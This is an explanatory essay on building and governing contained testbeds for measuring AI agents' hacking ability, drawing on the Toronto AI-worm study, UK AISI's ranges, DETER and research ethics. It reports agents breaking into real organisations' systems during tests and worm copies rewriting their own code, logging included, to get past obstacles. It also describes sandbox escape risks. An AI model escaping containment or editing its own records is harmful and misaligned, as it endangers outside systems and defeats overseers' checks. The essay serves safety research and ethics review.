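# Safe testbeds for AI cyber-capability research: building them, running them and publishing the results

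## What a cyber testbed is and what can go wrong

A cyber testbed is a set of machines on which researchers run attacks without harming anyone else's computers. The term also covers the network that joins the machines and everything that keeps that network closed. Security researchers have used testbeds for decades to study worms, viruses and floods of hostile traffic. More recently, people who evaluate AI systems have begun using them to find out how far a language model gets when told to break into computers.

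Quizzing a model can't settle whether it could break into a company network. A break-in is a long chain of steps, and a model can know every step and still lose track partway through. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) lists ways in which small models fail, such as retrying an attack that has already failed or forgetting a password they found an hour earlier. A quiz would not reveal these failures, or how much of the weakness disappears once good software around the model gives it the right information at the right moment. Many evaluations in 2023 did rely on quizzes, as Ghanem recalls in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), but his team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, skipped that stage and gave models practical hacking tasks.

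A model's size is a poor guide too. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break into a vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of themselves there. A Qwen model with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6–19% of attempts, while one with 27 billion reached 33%. GPT-5, a leading commercial model of the year before, managed 0%. The smaller Qwen was also the newer release, so size was not the only difference between the two, but nobody could have predicted these results from the models' specifications.

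The model needs something to attack. Researchers can't use other people's computers for legal and moral reasons. Those computers would also make poor laboratory equipment, because the real Internet's layout, software and hostile traffic change all the time. Benzel, Braden and colleagues therefore argued in *Design, Deployment, and Use of the DETER Testbed* that nobody could truly repeat a security experiment there, even if it were prudent to try.

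### A testbed in miniature

Suppose one physical server, the host, runs four virtual machines, which are simulated computers, each with its own operating system. Software on the host, called the hypervisor, runs the virtual machines and separates them from the host. Three of the machines are targets: a web server, an office workstation and a file server. The fourth is for the agent, a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line.

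The model runs elsewhere. The harness is the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. When the model issues a command, the harness passes it to the fourth machine and brings back the output. That machine is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent's commands execute. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes this layout, in which the harness stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. Some testbeds use a container instead of a virtual machine. Programs in a container share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host, so containers start quickly and use few resources but isolate programs less strongly.

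The researchers then place flaws, called seeded vulnerabilities, on the test machines for the agent to find. For example, the web server might run an old program with a known flaw that has a CVE, a public identifier for a specific software flaw, and a document on the workstation might contain the password to the file server. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses such a flaw to gain access or control. The agent succeeds if it reads a particular file on the last machine.

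One cable connects the host to the Internet. On this cable, the researchers set a default-deny rule for egress, which is traffic leaving the testbed. The rule blocks all traffic except what they expressly allow, and here they allow none. If the agent still tries to reach an Internet address, or attacks the hypervisor or the harness, that is an out-of-scope action, meaning an action against a system that the researchers did not authorise as a target. An attempt counts as out of scope even if it is blocked.

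UK AISI classifies isolation along three axes, all present in the miniature: which tools the harness offers, how well the sandbox protects the host, and what traffic the network allows.

### Puzzles, ranges and safeguards

Many AI hacking tests are simpler than this. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent connects to a vulnerable server and scores if it returns a string of text, the flag, hidden there. A program can grade thousands of attempts by comparing two strings. Ghanem lists several limitations of this format. The targets are nearly always Linux servers. Even the larger challenges consist of a handful of containers that can all connect to one another, so there is little to explore and few false trails. Almost no challenges include the defensive monitoring that a real intruder has to avoid. The result is only a yes or no, unless someone reads the logs to see how far the agent got.

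A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines that researchers build to be attacked or defended. In the ranges Ghanem describes, firewalls divide the network, the machines run different operating systems, and what the agent learns in one part may only become useful in another. Researchers can also score an agent on outcomes other than finding a string, such as extracting data or disrupting simulated industrial equipment. AISI builds its ranges from virtual machines inside a hypervisor on its own physical servers, partly because this lets it install unpatched software fairly safely.

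Even a good range tests somewhat less than a full attack on a company network. At the time of the talk, AISI's ranges started with the attacker already inside, because AISI thought there were plenty of ways to get in. The miniature also starts there, with the agent's machine on the same network as its targets.

Released AI products usually carry filters that block harmful requests. When the model or a filter refuses a task, researchers can't tell whether the model could have done it. To measure maximum capability, they therefore use safeguards-off testing, which runs the model without the product's filters. The resulting score overstates what an ordinary customer could get out of the product, but it is the right score for an attacker who gets round the filters or uses an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Guan and colleagues point out that a vendor's refusals and rate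 limits don't constrain a model that runs on the attacker's own or stolen machines. Switching the filters off also removes a safeguard that might have stopped an agent from attacking a stranger, so the testbed has to compensate for its absence.

### Three hazards

The most obvious hazard is escape, in which the agent reaches systems outside the testbed. Another is a leak, in which the attack code gets out through carelessness or theft, perhaps with the harness that makes a mediocre model good at attacking. Publication is also a hazard, because the results may teach attackers something even if there was no escape or leak.

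A testbed can fail through agent escape, theft or publication of dangerous details, and a measure against one of these does almost nothing to prevent the others. Blocking the network cable keeps the agent in, but it doesn't protect the copy of the exploit code on a researcher's laptop, which a thief can take without going near the hypervisor. Passwords and access lists keep the thief out of the code repository, but they don't stop an agent that finds an open network route. Neither precaution keeps the harness private once it is published in a paper's appendix, and cutting the appendix doesn't close any network routes.

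Guan and colleagues, the Toronto team that tested an AI-driven worm on a closed network, kept these measures separate. The hypervisor enforced the network controls. Only the team could read the source code, agent configurations and experimental data. The public manuscript leaves out the agent's tools and the structure of its reasoning. The team is arranging vetted access for other researchers, which means sharing code or data only with approved researchers under agreed conditions. If an agent finds a flaw that nobody planted, in software that real companies use, the usual procedure is coordinated disclosure, in which the researchers report the flaw privately to those who can fix it before making it public.

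The hazards overlap in places. Benzel and colleagues noted that malicious code can leave a sealed network in the data an experimenter takes out after a run. Blocking the network connection doesn't prevent this, because a person carries the code out by hand.

### Worms, malware sandboxes and DETER

Escape is an older problem than language models. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that can run on its own and send a fully working version of itself to other machines. The first programs called worms were benign. Shoch and Hupp used them at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto to spread useful computation over idle machines, as described in *The "Worm" Programs* (1982). One night they left a small test worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of machines crashed, some of them behind locked doors. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted while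 crossing the network. They used an emergency stop they had built in as a precaution, a single message that halted every running worm, but this left 100 dead machines around the building. Afterwards they wrote a separate program to watch the network and shut down any worm that grew past a set limit.

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, had no way to shut down the worm he released onto the Internet on 2 November 1988. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was. He had tried to limit the copying, but he misjudged how often the worm would reach machines it had already infected, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed. He and a friend sent out instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived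 too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. The trial court sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Writing before the trial, Spafford considered the motive unknown and was puzzled that so many people defended the release as an experiment. If it was one, it used the Internet as its testbed. Spafford also warned against overreacting, since the worm had affected under 5% of the machines on the network, for a few days at most. After another break-in later that month, the US defence research agency DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) as a central contact for such emergencies.

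The publication hazard arose within weeks. Spafford (1988) left almost all the source code out of his technical analysis of the worm because he was worried about how vulnerable Internet hosts still were. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* opens with a remark about the fine line between helping administrators and giving the "bad guys" a cookbook. It credits the remark to two people, including Robert Morris, the security expert whose son had written the worm.

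Analysts of malicious software, or malware, need to watch the code while it runs, as Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues explain in *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, so they run it in sandboxes. But much malware behaves normally only when it can communicate with other systems. A botnet, a group of hijacked machines under remote control, does little without orders. In *Practical Containment for Measuring Modern Malware Systems*, Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) wanted to give specimens enough outside contact to behave naturally but too little to hurt anyone. They found that researchers who measured malware often treated containment superficially and sometimes ignored it altogether.

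DETER was an attempt to build one contained testbed that many researchers could share. The US National Science Foundation and Department of Homeland Security funded it in 2003, and it went live in March 2004. By 2007 it had about 300 computers at two sites in California, which researchers could use remotely. The machines in an experiment communicated over a physically separate network that could not carry traffic anywhere else. The builders added firewalls as a second barrier in case someone plugged a cable into the wrong port.

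Even so, DETER was cautious about real malware. Most of its malware experiments had used simulated worms, which imitated spreading without infecting anything, and using real malware meant disconnecting the testbed from the Internet. Ostrenga, Schwab and Braden's *A Plan for Malware Containment in the DETER Testbed* proposed four risk classes, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for germs. Under the plan, DETER would fully support only malware that commercial antivirus scanners recognised, because otherwise nobody could automatically check that the results leaving the testbed were clean. Unknown malware would still need a completely isolated room. The paper also reports that every loss of containment at DETER had come from experimental changes to the testbed's own control software, not from malware.

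By 2023, DeterLab had served more than 1,000 research users and more than 20,000 education users, according to *DeterLab Testbed for Cybersecurity Experimentation* (Benzel, Mirkovic and colleagues, 2023). People still build testbeds for conventional malware. Marlow and Needham describe how, in 2024, a team in Illinois working with an insurance-sector partner let a worm spread through closed networks of Windows 10 machines.

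### When the contained program can reason

DETER's rules relied on someone knowing beforehand what a program would do. Antivirus signatures could provide some of that knowledge. Applicants might also have to describe how their experiment would behave, so that operators could suspend any run that strayed too far from the description. These rules suit an agent poorly because it works out its attack as it goes. There is no signature to look up, and UK AISI notes that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need, how skilled it will be or whether it will pursue its own goals. An agent probably belongs with unknown malware on DETER's scale, but the completely isolated room DETER reserved for that category is awkward for an agent, because the harness has to reach into the sandbox and the model often runs on someone else's servers.

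An agent can also adapt when a route is blocked, by reading the error message, looking around and trying something else. The Morris worm carried a short list of ways in, and a machine was safe from it if none of them worked. An agent is therefore much more likely than a fixed program to find a mistake in the firewall settings, even if it intends no harm. In its undated account of the toolkit, UK AISI named accidental damage to infrastructure as the main current concern and treated models attacking their own sandboxes as a more distant one, though it was already studying defences against such models and considering how an agent might attack the harness from inside. By the summer of 2026, agents under test at more than one AI company had broken into the systems of real organisations.

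## Deciding whether to run the experiment

A team planning a cyber experiment needs a good reason to run it. A sensible review starts with the team writing down the question it wants to answer. The team then asks whether a less dangerous experiment would answer it, lists the people the experiment could harm, decides which features to leave out, gets approval, and sets the conditions for stopping. The order matters because nobody can judge whether a less dangerous experiment would do until the question is written down, and approval means little while the design is still growing.

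The Toronto worm is a hard case for such a review, because its builders set out to make a program that spreads. They have publicly explained many of their choices.

### The question and the smallest experiment that answers it

A useful question is one that an experiment could answer. "How dangerous are AI hackers?" is too vague. In the miniature testbed, the team might ask whether a particular model can find the password on the workstation and use it to open the file server. Testing this requires two targets, but not an agent that can copy itself. If the team only wants to know whether the model can exploit the old program on the web server, a capture-the-flag challenge would be enough.

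Guan and colleagues asked whether small, free models are too weak and unreliable to be a real threat, or whether someone could adapt them to attack whole networks. They thought the public debate had focused on the largest models, which can find previously unknown flaws, and had dismissed the small ones without good evidence.

Earlier work had covered parts of the question but hadn't answered it for small models. Researchers had shown that agents could copy themselves onto new machines, but not that they could break into one machine after another to do it. Others had written a prompt that copied itself between AI email assistants. An attack system called Incalmo had succeeded in 37 of 40 test networks, and another, ARTEMIS, had outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live company network. Guan and colleagues point out that both systems relied on large commercial models and neither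 copied itself. An assessment of 17 models had put all of them in its green zone for cyber attacks, because none had completed a whole attack against good defences.

A sceptic can accept all this and still object that the team could have shown the threat with a more limited experiment, for example by testing the stages separately. They could have sent an agent that couldn't copy itself against each target, always from the same starting machine. Then they could have given an agent a machine it already controlled and checked whether it could install a working copy there, without letting the copy attack anything. The success rates from the two tests would give a rough estimate of how fast a worm might spread. The experiment by Air and colleagues, in which models broke into a machine and set up a copy of themselves, tested much of this without a program that keeps spreading for days.

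The staged tests would miss some interactions between machines and between copies of the worm. A password that an agent steals from one machine may work on another. Copies on weak machines have to borrow computing power from stronger machines that the worm has already captured, and this arrangement might fail after a few hours. Several copies may also try the same difficult target in different ways until one gets in. Researchers could simulate these interactions, but the simulation would rest on the very assumptions about small models' behavior that the team wanted to check.

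I think this objection succeeds against the broad claim that a small model can break into varied machines and install itself on them, because staged tests would have been enough to show that. It fails against the narrower claim that the process keeps itself going, which staged tests would not have shown. It is less clear whether the narrower claim justified building a working worm, partly because the test network was easy to attack. Every machine on it had at least one exploitable flaw, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The experiment could show that such a worm is possible, but not how far it would get in a well-defended company.

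As a middle course, a person could have approved every new copy before it started. This would have made the runs slower and easier to stop, but it would have done little about theft, because the code is dangerous from the day it first works, however short the runs are.

One of the team's published justifications is that similar research is probably under way elsewhere, including among criminals and hostile states, so keeping quiet would be unethical. That is a reason to publish a finding one already has, but a poor reason to build the worm, because it would excuse building almost any weapon that somebody else might be working on. The better argument for running the experiment is that public policy rested on an assumption about small models that nobody had properly tested.

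### Who could come to harm

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known ethical framework for this kind of work. It adapts the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to the ethics of medical and behavioural research, to research on computers and networks. The report was funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. It offers guidance but doesn't propose any means of enforcement.

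The framework starts with a list of everyone with a stake in the research, including researchers, computer users, network owners, the police, other parts of government and society at large. The list also includes malicious actors, whose interests researchers should understand to avoid serving them. In an experiment with a worm, the people most at risk are the owners of machines outside the testbed and anyone who depends on those machines, such as hospital patients. They don't take part in the research and probably won't hear of it unless something goes wrong.

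Belmont's three principles were respect for persons, beneficence and justice, and *The Menlo Report* adds respect for law and public interest.

Respect for persons usually means getting informed consent, so that people know what the research involves and are free to refuse. The team can't get consent from the owners of machines that an escaped worm might reach, because nobody knows which machines those would be. Under the US rules the report describes, an ethics board can waive consent when getting it is impracticable, but only if the research carries no more than minimal risk. Research with a working worm is unlikely to meet that condition. The team therefore has to keep the worm on machines whose owners have consented, usually the team's own. It should also fill those machines with invented files and accounts, since a copy of a real mail server would contain the emails of people who had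 not consented.

Beneficence means avoiding harm where possible and weighing any remaining harm against the likely benefits. *The Menlo Report* gives the example of a researcher who runs live malware to watch how criminals control it. Even behind several layers of protection, the malware could accidentally infect someone else's computer. The report advises weighing that risk against the risks computer users tolerate every day, including malware infections, and against the value of understanding the malware.

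This reasoning suits malware that is already loose, because an accidental infection adds only a little to an existing problem. It is much less suited to a new worm that can attack machines in ways existing malware can't, because everyday infections are a poor guide to the damage such a worm might do. A better comparison is the WannaCry worm of 2017, which used a single flaw to disrupt critical infrastructure in 150 countries. *The Menlo Report* asks researchers to prepare for unlikely events with severe consequences, which clearly include the escape of a worm.

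The principle of justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. Researchers shouldn't pick their subjects for convenience, for example by testing a worm on a student network because it is nearby. A harder problem is that an escape or a leak would mostly harm organisations that are slow to repair their software, while the research first benefits those with staff who read security papers. *The Menlo Report* notes that attackers may use information about a flaw faster than defenders can fix it. A team that demonstrates an attack could reduce this unfairness by also working on defences that small organisations can use.

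The principle of respect for law and public interest covers legal checks and openness about methods, results and risks. Full openness is a problem when the experiment involves a worm, because a complete account of the method would help people copy it. *The Menlo Report* allows for this by asking researchers to make their records available "responsibly", in line with the balance of risks and benefits. At a minimum, someone outside the team should be able to examine anything withheld from the public.

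### What to leave out

After choosing an experiment, the team can make the program less dangerous by leaving out whatever the research question doesn't require. Guan and colleagues left out the features that make malware hard to find or remove. Their worm doesn't encrypt its communications, change its code to avoid recognition, erase its traces or disguise its use of other people's processors. The researchers gave it no instructions or tools for hiding, and it attacks only known kinds of flaws and mistakes.

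These omissions suit the question, because a worm doesn't need to hide on a network without defenders. They also make a stolen copy less useful and an escaped one easier to catch. However, the experiment provides little evidence about detection. The worm left regular traces that monitoring software could look for, but Guan and colleagues warn that a future attacker could use the same reasoning ability to avoid leaving them.

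The team also barred the worm from using any passwords for commercial AI services or cloud computers that it found on captured machines. This restriction let the team show that the worm could work without any company's model. It also made the experiment safer, because a worm that depended on outside services would have needed a route out of the testbed.

The researchers left out stealth, but they also helped the worm copy itself. The small model kept making mistakes when it tried to install copies of itself, so they wrote tools that handled most of the installation, rather than stopping and reporting the failure. They argue, reasonably, that a test should measure a model together with the software around it, since a real attacker would write such software too. But the tools made the worm better at copying itself, which is what makes worms dangerous. A reviewer should look at both the decision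 to leave out stealth and the decision to improve copying.

Researchers can write beside each planned feature which part of the question depends on it, and drop the features with no entry. Anyone who wants to add a feature later has to reopen the list. This small inconvenience is probably useful.

### Who can approve it

University researchers usually take ethical questions to an ethics board, known in the United States as an institutional review board. These boards exist to protect human subjects. The US rules define a human subject as a living person whom a researcher studies by interacting with them or by obtaining private information that identifies them. An experiment that runs a worm on the team's own machines, among invented employees, has no human subjects. The people the worm could hurt are outside the experiment, and the standard review form has no section that covers them.

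*The Menlo Report* proposes asking whether research could harm people, including those who are not its subjects. It also describes practical obstacles to ethics review. Many computing researchers never contact their ethics review board, either because they don't know they're required to or because they think the requirement doesn't apply to them. Boards often lack technical expertise and may wrongly exempt a risky project or give it a shortened review. Researchers must also report any "serious adverse event", but nobody has settled what counts as one in computing.

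Conferences have filled part of the gap. USENIX, which runs one of the main security research conferences, set detailed rules in its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026). Every paper submitted to the 2026 conference had to include an ethics appendix of up to a page. By default, authors had to identify everyone the research might affect, including themselves and society at large, and describe the possible harms, including rights violations that cause no visible damage. They also had to say what they had done about each harm and what they had left unaddressed. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate.

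USENIX asked authors to justify doing the research and publishing it separately, and said that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to do the research. It told them not to pick the answer they wanted and then look for an argument, and suggested asking how somebody outside the project would judge it. Copying an earlier paper's procedure isn't enough, because circumstances change. Approval from an ethics board isn't enough either, because USENIX doesn't expect boards to understand security research well.

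Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* reports that two other leading conferences, IEEE Security and Privacy and ACM CCS, have also emphasised ethical review. For its 2027 conference, USENIX strongly encourages the ethics appendix but no longer requires it. Reviewers still judge the ethics of every paper and can reject one on those grounds. However, USENIX wants to reserve serious effort for research with new or substantial risks, which would clearly include work on a self-spreading AI program.

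A conference can reject a paper, but only after the researchers have run the experiment. It also has no power over a company or government body that never submits its work. Somebody with authority over the project has to review it before the experiment starts.

At Toronto, Guan and colleagues worked with the university's research and information security offices and with Canadian authorities. They report that they "found that new institutional processes had to be designed" for research of this kind. Toronto is a large research university, so a smaller institution would probably have even fewer existing processes to draw on. The team recommends that experts review the containment separately from the scientific paper, against minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and emergency stops. It also suggests borrowing from biosecurity, where reviewers have long dealt with research that could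 help people do harm.

Independent review matters here partly because researchers currently assess the risks of their own projects. Nicolas Papernot, who started and supervised the Toronto project, also wrote its ethics statement and coordinated the assessment of misuse risks with the university and government partners. This is acceptable because USENIX expects authors to write their own ethics analysis, and they know the project best. But they have also put a lot of time into it, and a supervisor rarely has much to gain by concluding that it shouldn't go ahead. Scientific peer review doesn't solve this, because reviewers mostly judge whether the results are right. A reviewer of the containment would need to understand networks, see the code and have the power to stop the experiment before the first run.

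### What the law allows

*The Menlo Report* asks researchers to find out which laws, contracts and other private agreements apply to their work. USENIX's 2026 rules contain only one sentence on legality. For a testbed, the main legal question is whether the person in charge of a computer has authorised what happens to it.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits various kinds of unauthorised access to computers, as well as knowingly sending code in order to damage a computer without authorisation. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 treats an act as unauthorised if the person doing it has neither the right to decide what happens to the computer nor the consent of someone who does. Under either law, a team may generally attack machines that it owns and controls, because it can authorise the attack itself.

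A team can authorize attacks only on systems it controls. On a rented cloud server, the team may control the virtual machines while the provider owns the hypervisor underneath, so an agent that attacks the hypervisor is attacking the provider's system. A university laboratory may have the same problem with the campus network. A cloud or AI provider's terms of service may also forbid attack experiments that criminal law allows. USENIX expects authors who break such terms to have weighed the risks first and concluded that breaking them was appropriate.

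If a program escapes, good intentions may not protect the researchers much from liability. When the Second Circuit upheld Morris's conviction, it ruled that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not the damage. Morris had released his worm on purpose, however. It is harder to say whether researchers would be guilty if an agent found its own way out of a closed testbed, because the main offences in both countries depend on what a person intended or knew. The answer would probably depend largely on whether the researchers expected the agent to get out. A civil claim for negligence wouldn't require any intention to break in.

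The two countries differ more over attack tools. The US Act has no general offence of possessing attack code, although it does cover sending out such code to cause damage and some trafficking in passwords. In the UK, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to make or obtain a tool intending that somebody use it for a computer crime. Supplying a tool is also an offence if the supplier believes that somebody is likely to use it that way. A researcher who writes a worm solely for a closed network lacks the criminal intention, but sending a copy to a stranger is riskier. Under Crown Prosecution Service guidance, prosecutors in England and Wales consider, among other things, whether a tool has widespread legitimate uses. An ordinary network scanner clearly does, unlike a purpose-built worm. The law of more than one country may also apply to a single project. The Toronto team,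 for example, included a researcher at Cambridge.

Good-faith security research has only partial legal protection in the United States. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for such research, meaning work to test or fix security flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. This is a charging policy, so a later administration can withdraw it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop private lawsuits. A separate exemption from US copyright law, which the Librarian of Congress renewed in October 2024, lets security researchers bypass digital locks on devices they have lawfully acquired.

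The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 came into force without a specific defence for security research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating one for researchers who find and report flaws. Such a defence would mainly help people who examine other people's systems. A team that stays on its own machines would hardly need it, and it may not cover a team whose agent escapes the testbed.

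### Conditions for stopping

Before the first run, the team should write down what would make them stop the experiment. Shoch and Hupp had an emergency stop ready when they needed it, while Morris had none. *The Menlo Report* recommends preparing a list of people to contact if something goes wrong. It also suggests involving the institution's risk managers and press office as well as the ethics board.

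Since nobody has defined a serious adverse event for this kind of research, the team has to define its own. Any out-of-scope action should count, even if it fails. A copy of the agent on a machine that wasn't in the plan is another good reason to stop the experiment. So is a monitoring failure, because the team can no longer tell whether either of the other events has happened. It helps if these conditions can be applied without judgment, because a researcher who has waited days for a result is poorly placed to decide late at night whether a strange connection is important.

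The plan should also name the people who can stop a run, including everyone who is watching it. In its 2026 rules, USENIX asks teams to consider differences in power within the group, so that the most junior members can make the decisions that are right for them. A doctoral student should be able to refuse to work on a worm without damaging their career, and to stop a running worm without first finding the professor.

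The team should also stop once the agent has answered the question, because further runs add risk and little information. It should therefore decide in advance how many runs it needs. If the model changes, the project should go back to review even if the network and harness stay the same, because a stronger model may find a way out that the old one missed. Guan and colleagues consider their precautions sufficient for the worm they tested but expect more capable models to need extra layers of defence.

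In its 2026 rules, USENIX specifically calls it unethical for researchers to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway, and then write up how others might avoid it. A team that feels free to waive a stopping condition during a run comes close to doing this.

A worm's code still exists after the experiment ends, so the team has to decide what to do with it. *The Menlo Report* tells researchers to destroy sensitive records about people at the end of a project, after a reasonable period for checking the results, or else to keep protecting them as carefully as before. The team should make the same choice about the worm's code, and should name the person responsible for that choice before writing the code.

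## Building the network that will be attacked

Once an experiment is approved, the team has to build a network for the agent to attack. A more realistic network makes the results more useful, but it takes more time and money to build and often makes failures harder to explain. The team has to decide how many machines to include and what kinds, which flaws to plant and how densely, whether anyone will defend the network, and what counts as a success.

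The Toronto network, FakeCorp, is a useful example because Guan and colleagues published most of its design. It had 33 virtual machines. They released the worm into it from a single attacking machine in 15 separate seven-day runs, using the same open-weight model each time.

UK AISI built The Last Ones, a range with a 32-step attack path, and later a harder range, Zero Energy. A team at Fudan University built AgentCyberRange, a public collection of eight ranges and 15 vulnerable web applications (Liu, Dai et al., *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, 2026).

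### Machines and layout

Real companies run a mix of systems, and a model that is good at attacking Linux servers may be poor at attacking Windows servers. FakeCorp had 25 Linux machines, four Windows servers and four small devices, including a printer and a camera. Five of the Linux machines stood in for computers with a GPU, the kind of processor that runs language models.

Each extra system needs its own installation, flaws and checks. Variety can also weaken isolation. The most minimal hypervisors give an attacker less to exploit, but Guan and colleagues couldn't use them because some of their machines ran Windows and others needed direct access to a GPU.

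The team also had too few GPUs. The model fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the worm is meant to install its own copy of the model whenever it captures a machine with such a GPU. Running 15 simultaneous tests with five GPUs each would have required 75, but the team had 30. It put them in a shared pool that ran the model for every copy of the worm. The worm could still capture the five GPU machines in each run, but this gave it no extra computing power.

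The team tested that step separately, on machines with real GPUs that the agent already controlled. The agent got the model running and launched a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. In the main runs, the worm spread for a week with its model running on the researchers' GPUs. No reported run combined spreading with setting up the model on captured machines, which weakens the case for building the complete worm instead of testing it in stages. The team also warns that the worm may have spread faster than it would have from a single GPU.

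FakeCorp's network was flat, so every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case, since dividing a network into segments limits what an intruder can reach from one captured machine. On a flat network, an agent that gets stuck can try another target. The experiment therefore couldn't test how well the worm would cross between segments.

AgentCyberRange tests whether an agent can move between networks. Each range has 15 to 23 machines on three to seven separate networks, and only a few machines connect one network to another. The agent has to capture a connecting machine before it can reach the network behind it. A single difficult machine can therefore end the attack early, and the researchers then learn nothing about how the agent would do against the machines further in. On a flat network, the agent can try every target, so each run produces more data.

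AgentCyberRange uses containers, and its experiments ran on one 32-core server, so other teams can copy it cheaply. However, it leaves out Windows domains, which many companies use to manage their accounts and computers.

Zero Energy has three groups of Windows domains, for a fictional company's offices, its administrators and its researchers. AISI took five months to build it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, with help from a security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI had to switch off one of Windows' protections because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The range also has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old software.

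### Known flaws and general weaknesses

The simplest flaw to seed is a published one, because the team can install an old version of a program and know exactly what is wrong with it. Guan and colleagues took eleven such flaws from a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which helps answer the objection that the targets were artificial. But the model may have read about a published flaw during training, perhaps along with working attack code, so a good score could partly reflect memory.

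FakeCorp therefore also contained general weaknesses, such as default passwords, careless file permissions and web pages that don't validate user input. These have no CVE or ready-made exploit, so the agent has to work out how each weakness applies to the particular machine. They take longer to build because somebody has to design each one to be neither obvious nor impossible. They are also harder to grade because an agent may describe the same weakness in many ways.

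The worm did about equally well on published flaws and general weaknesses, so recalling exploits was probably not the main reason for its success. Averaged over the machines, it identified 80% of the published flaws and 83% of the general weaknesses. When it had identified the problem, it took over the machine 52% of the time for published flaws and 55% for general weaknesses.

Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines. However, its harness could look up public documents about the flaws, including instructions for exploiting two of them. The result shows that the worm could use newly published information, but it doesn't show that a small model can discover new flaws by itself.

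AgentCyberRange's web applications contain 110 flaws. Liu and colleagues wrote 36 of these, 56 were already public, and 18 were real but unpublished. Unpublished flaws are the best protection against memorised answers, but using them takes more work. The team first had to report them to the software's developers, and in some cases waited for a repair before adding the flaw to the test. A benchmark that anyone can download will also eventually end up in training data.

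Real software contains flaws that the team didn't plant. Agents in AgentCyberRange found some of these, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI workflows. The benchmark score doesn't count these discoveries, so somebody has to check them by hand.

Seeding can also go wrong. A setup error made one FakeCorp machine impossible to exploit in 10 of the 15 runs. In another run, the team accidentally included a file of the test machines' administrator passwords with the worm's code. The worm found the passwords and spread much faster, so the team left that run out of its results. Mistakes like these change the score even when the model is the same. A person or script should try every intended attack on a fresh copy of the network before the first run and after any change to the setup.

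### How densely to seed

Making every machine vulnerable, as in FakeCorp, is efficient for a first experiment because each machine provides evidence about a particular kind of flaw. But the agent then does not have to search for the few machines worth attacking, which is much of a real attacker's work.

Only 43 of the 156 machines in AgentCyberRange are on an attack path, and the rest are decoys or supporting services. Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on machines with no usable weakness and were bad at judging which targets looked promising. The Toronto worm would probably have spread more slowly through a network like this, but we can't estimate how much more slowly from FakeCorp's results. Runs on a sparse network have to be longer, and each run yields less information.

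Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route, so a model that succeeds can't be suspected of merely following a trail left by the designers. But failures are hard to interpret, because as long as every model fails, nobody knows whether the range is difficult or impossible. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, became much more informative once two newer models had succeeded. The Last Ones has a planned path, so researchers know that a solution exists and can count how many of the 32 steps an agent completes.

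### Whether anyone defends the network

FakeCorp's machines kept ordinary logs, but nobody acted on them, so the experiment can't show how quickly a security team would have stopped the worm. A team would have had time to try to stop it, since the worm took about five days to reach half the network.

Leaving out defenders makes the results easier to explain. If an agent fails on a defended network, the researchers have to work out whether it couldn't break in or broke in and was caught. Human defenders would be expensive for 15 runs of a week each, and they would learn from each run, so the last agent would face a better defence than the first. Automated defenders behave more consistently but are a poor substitute for people who understand their own network.

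Some of AgentCyberRange's ranges include antivirus software and honeypots, which are fake services meant to catch intruders. In a few, a simulated defender reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. The agents could sometimes recover after the antivirus software removed their tools, but they repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings that a real security team might have acted on.

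Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, therefore warned that the results don't show that a model could evade capable defenders (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). A team with the resources should test the same network with and without defenders. The difference between the scores would measure the defenders' effect.

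### What counts as taking over a machine

Guan and colleagues counted a machine as taken over only if the worm could run commands on it with full administrator rights. The worm could often copy itself with fewer rights, but they chose the stricter standard because it tests whether an agent can carry out an attack in several stages.

The worm's software sent its plans, commands and results to a central database, and these logs were useful for reconstructing what an agent tried and when. But the logging code was part of the worm, and a copy that controlled a machine could change its own code there. Some copies did rewrite parts of their code to get past obstacles. The reported changes weren't attempts to falsify the results, but when a program can edit its own logging code, its logs shouldn't be the only record of what it did.

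The team therefore checked the machines independently. After each run, a separate script logged in to every machine with passwords set up beforehand. It looked for running copies of the worm, the remote-access program that the worm leaves behind, and traces of copies that had since stopped. Another program connected from the hypervisor to that remote-access program and tested whether it had administrator rights. The team reported only the results on which the logs and the independent checks agreed.

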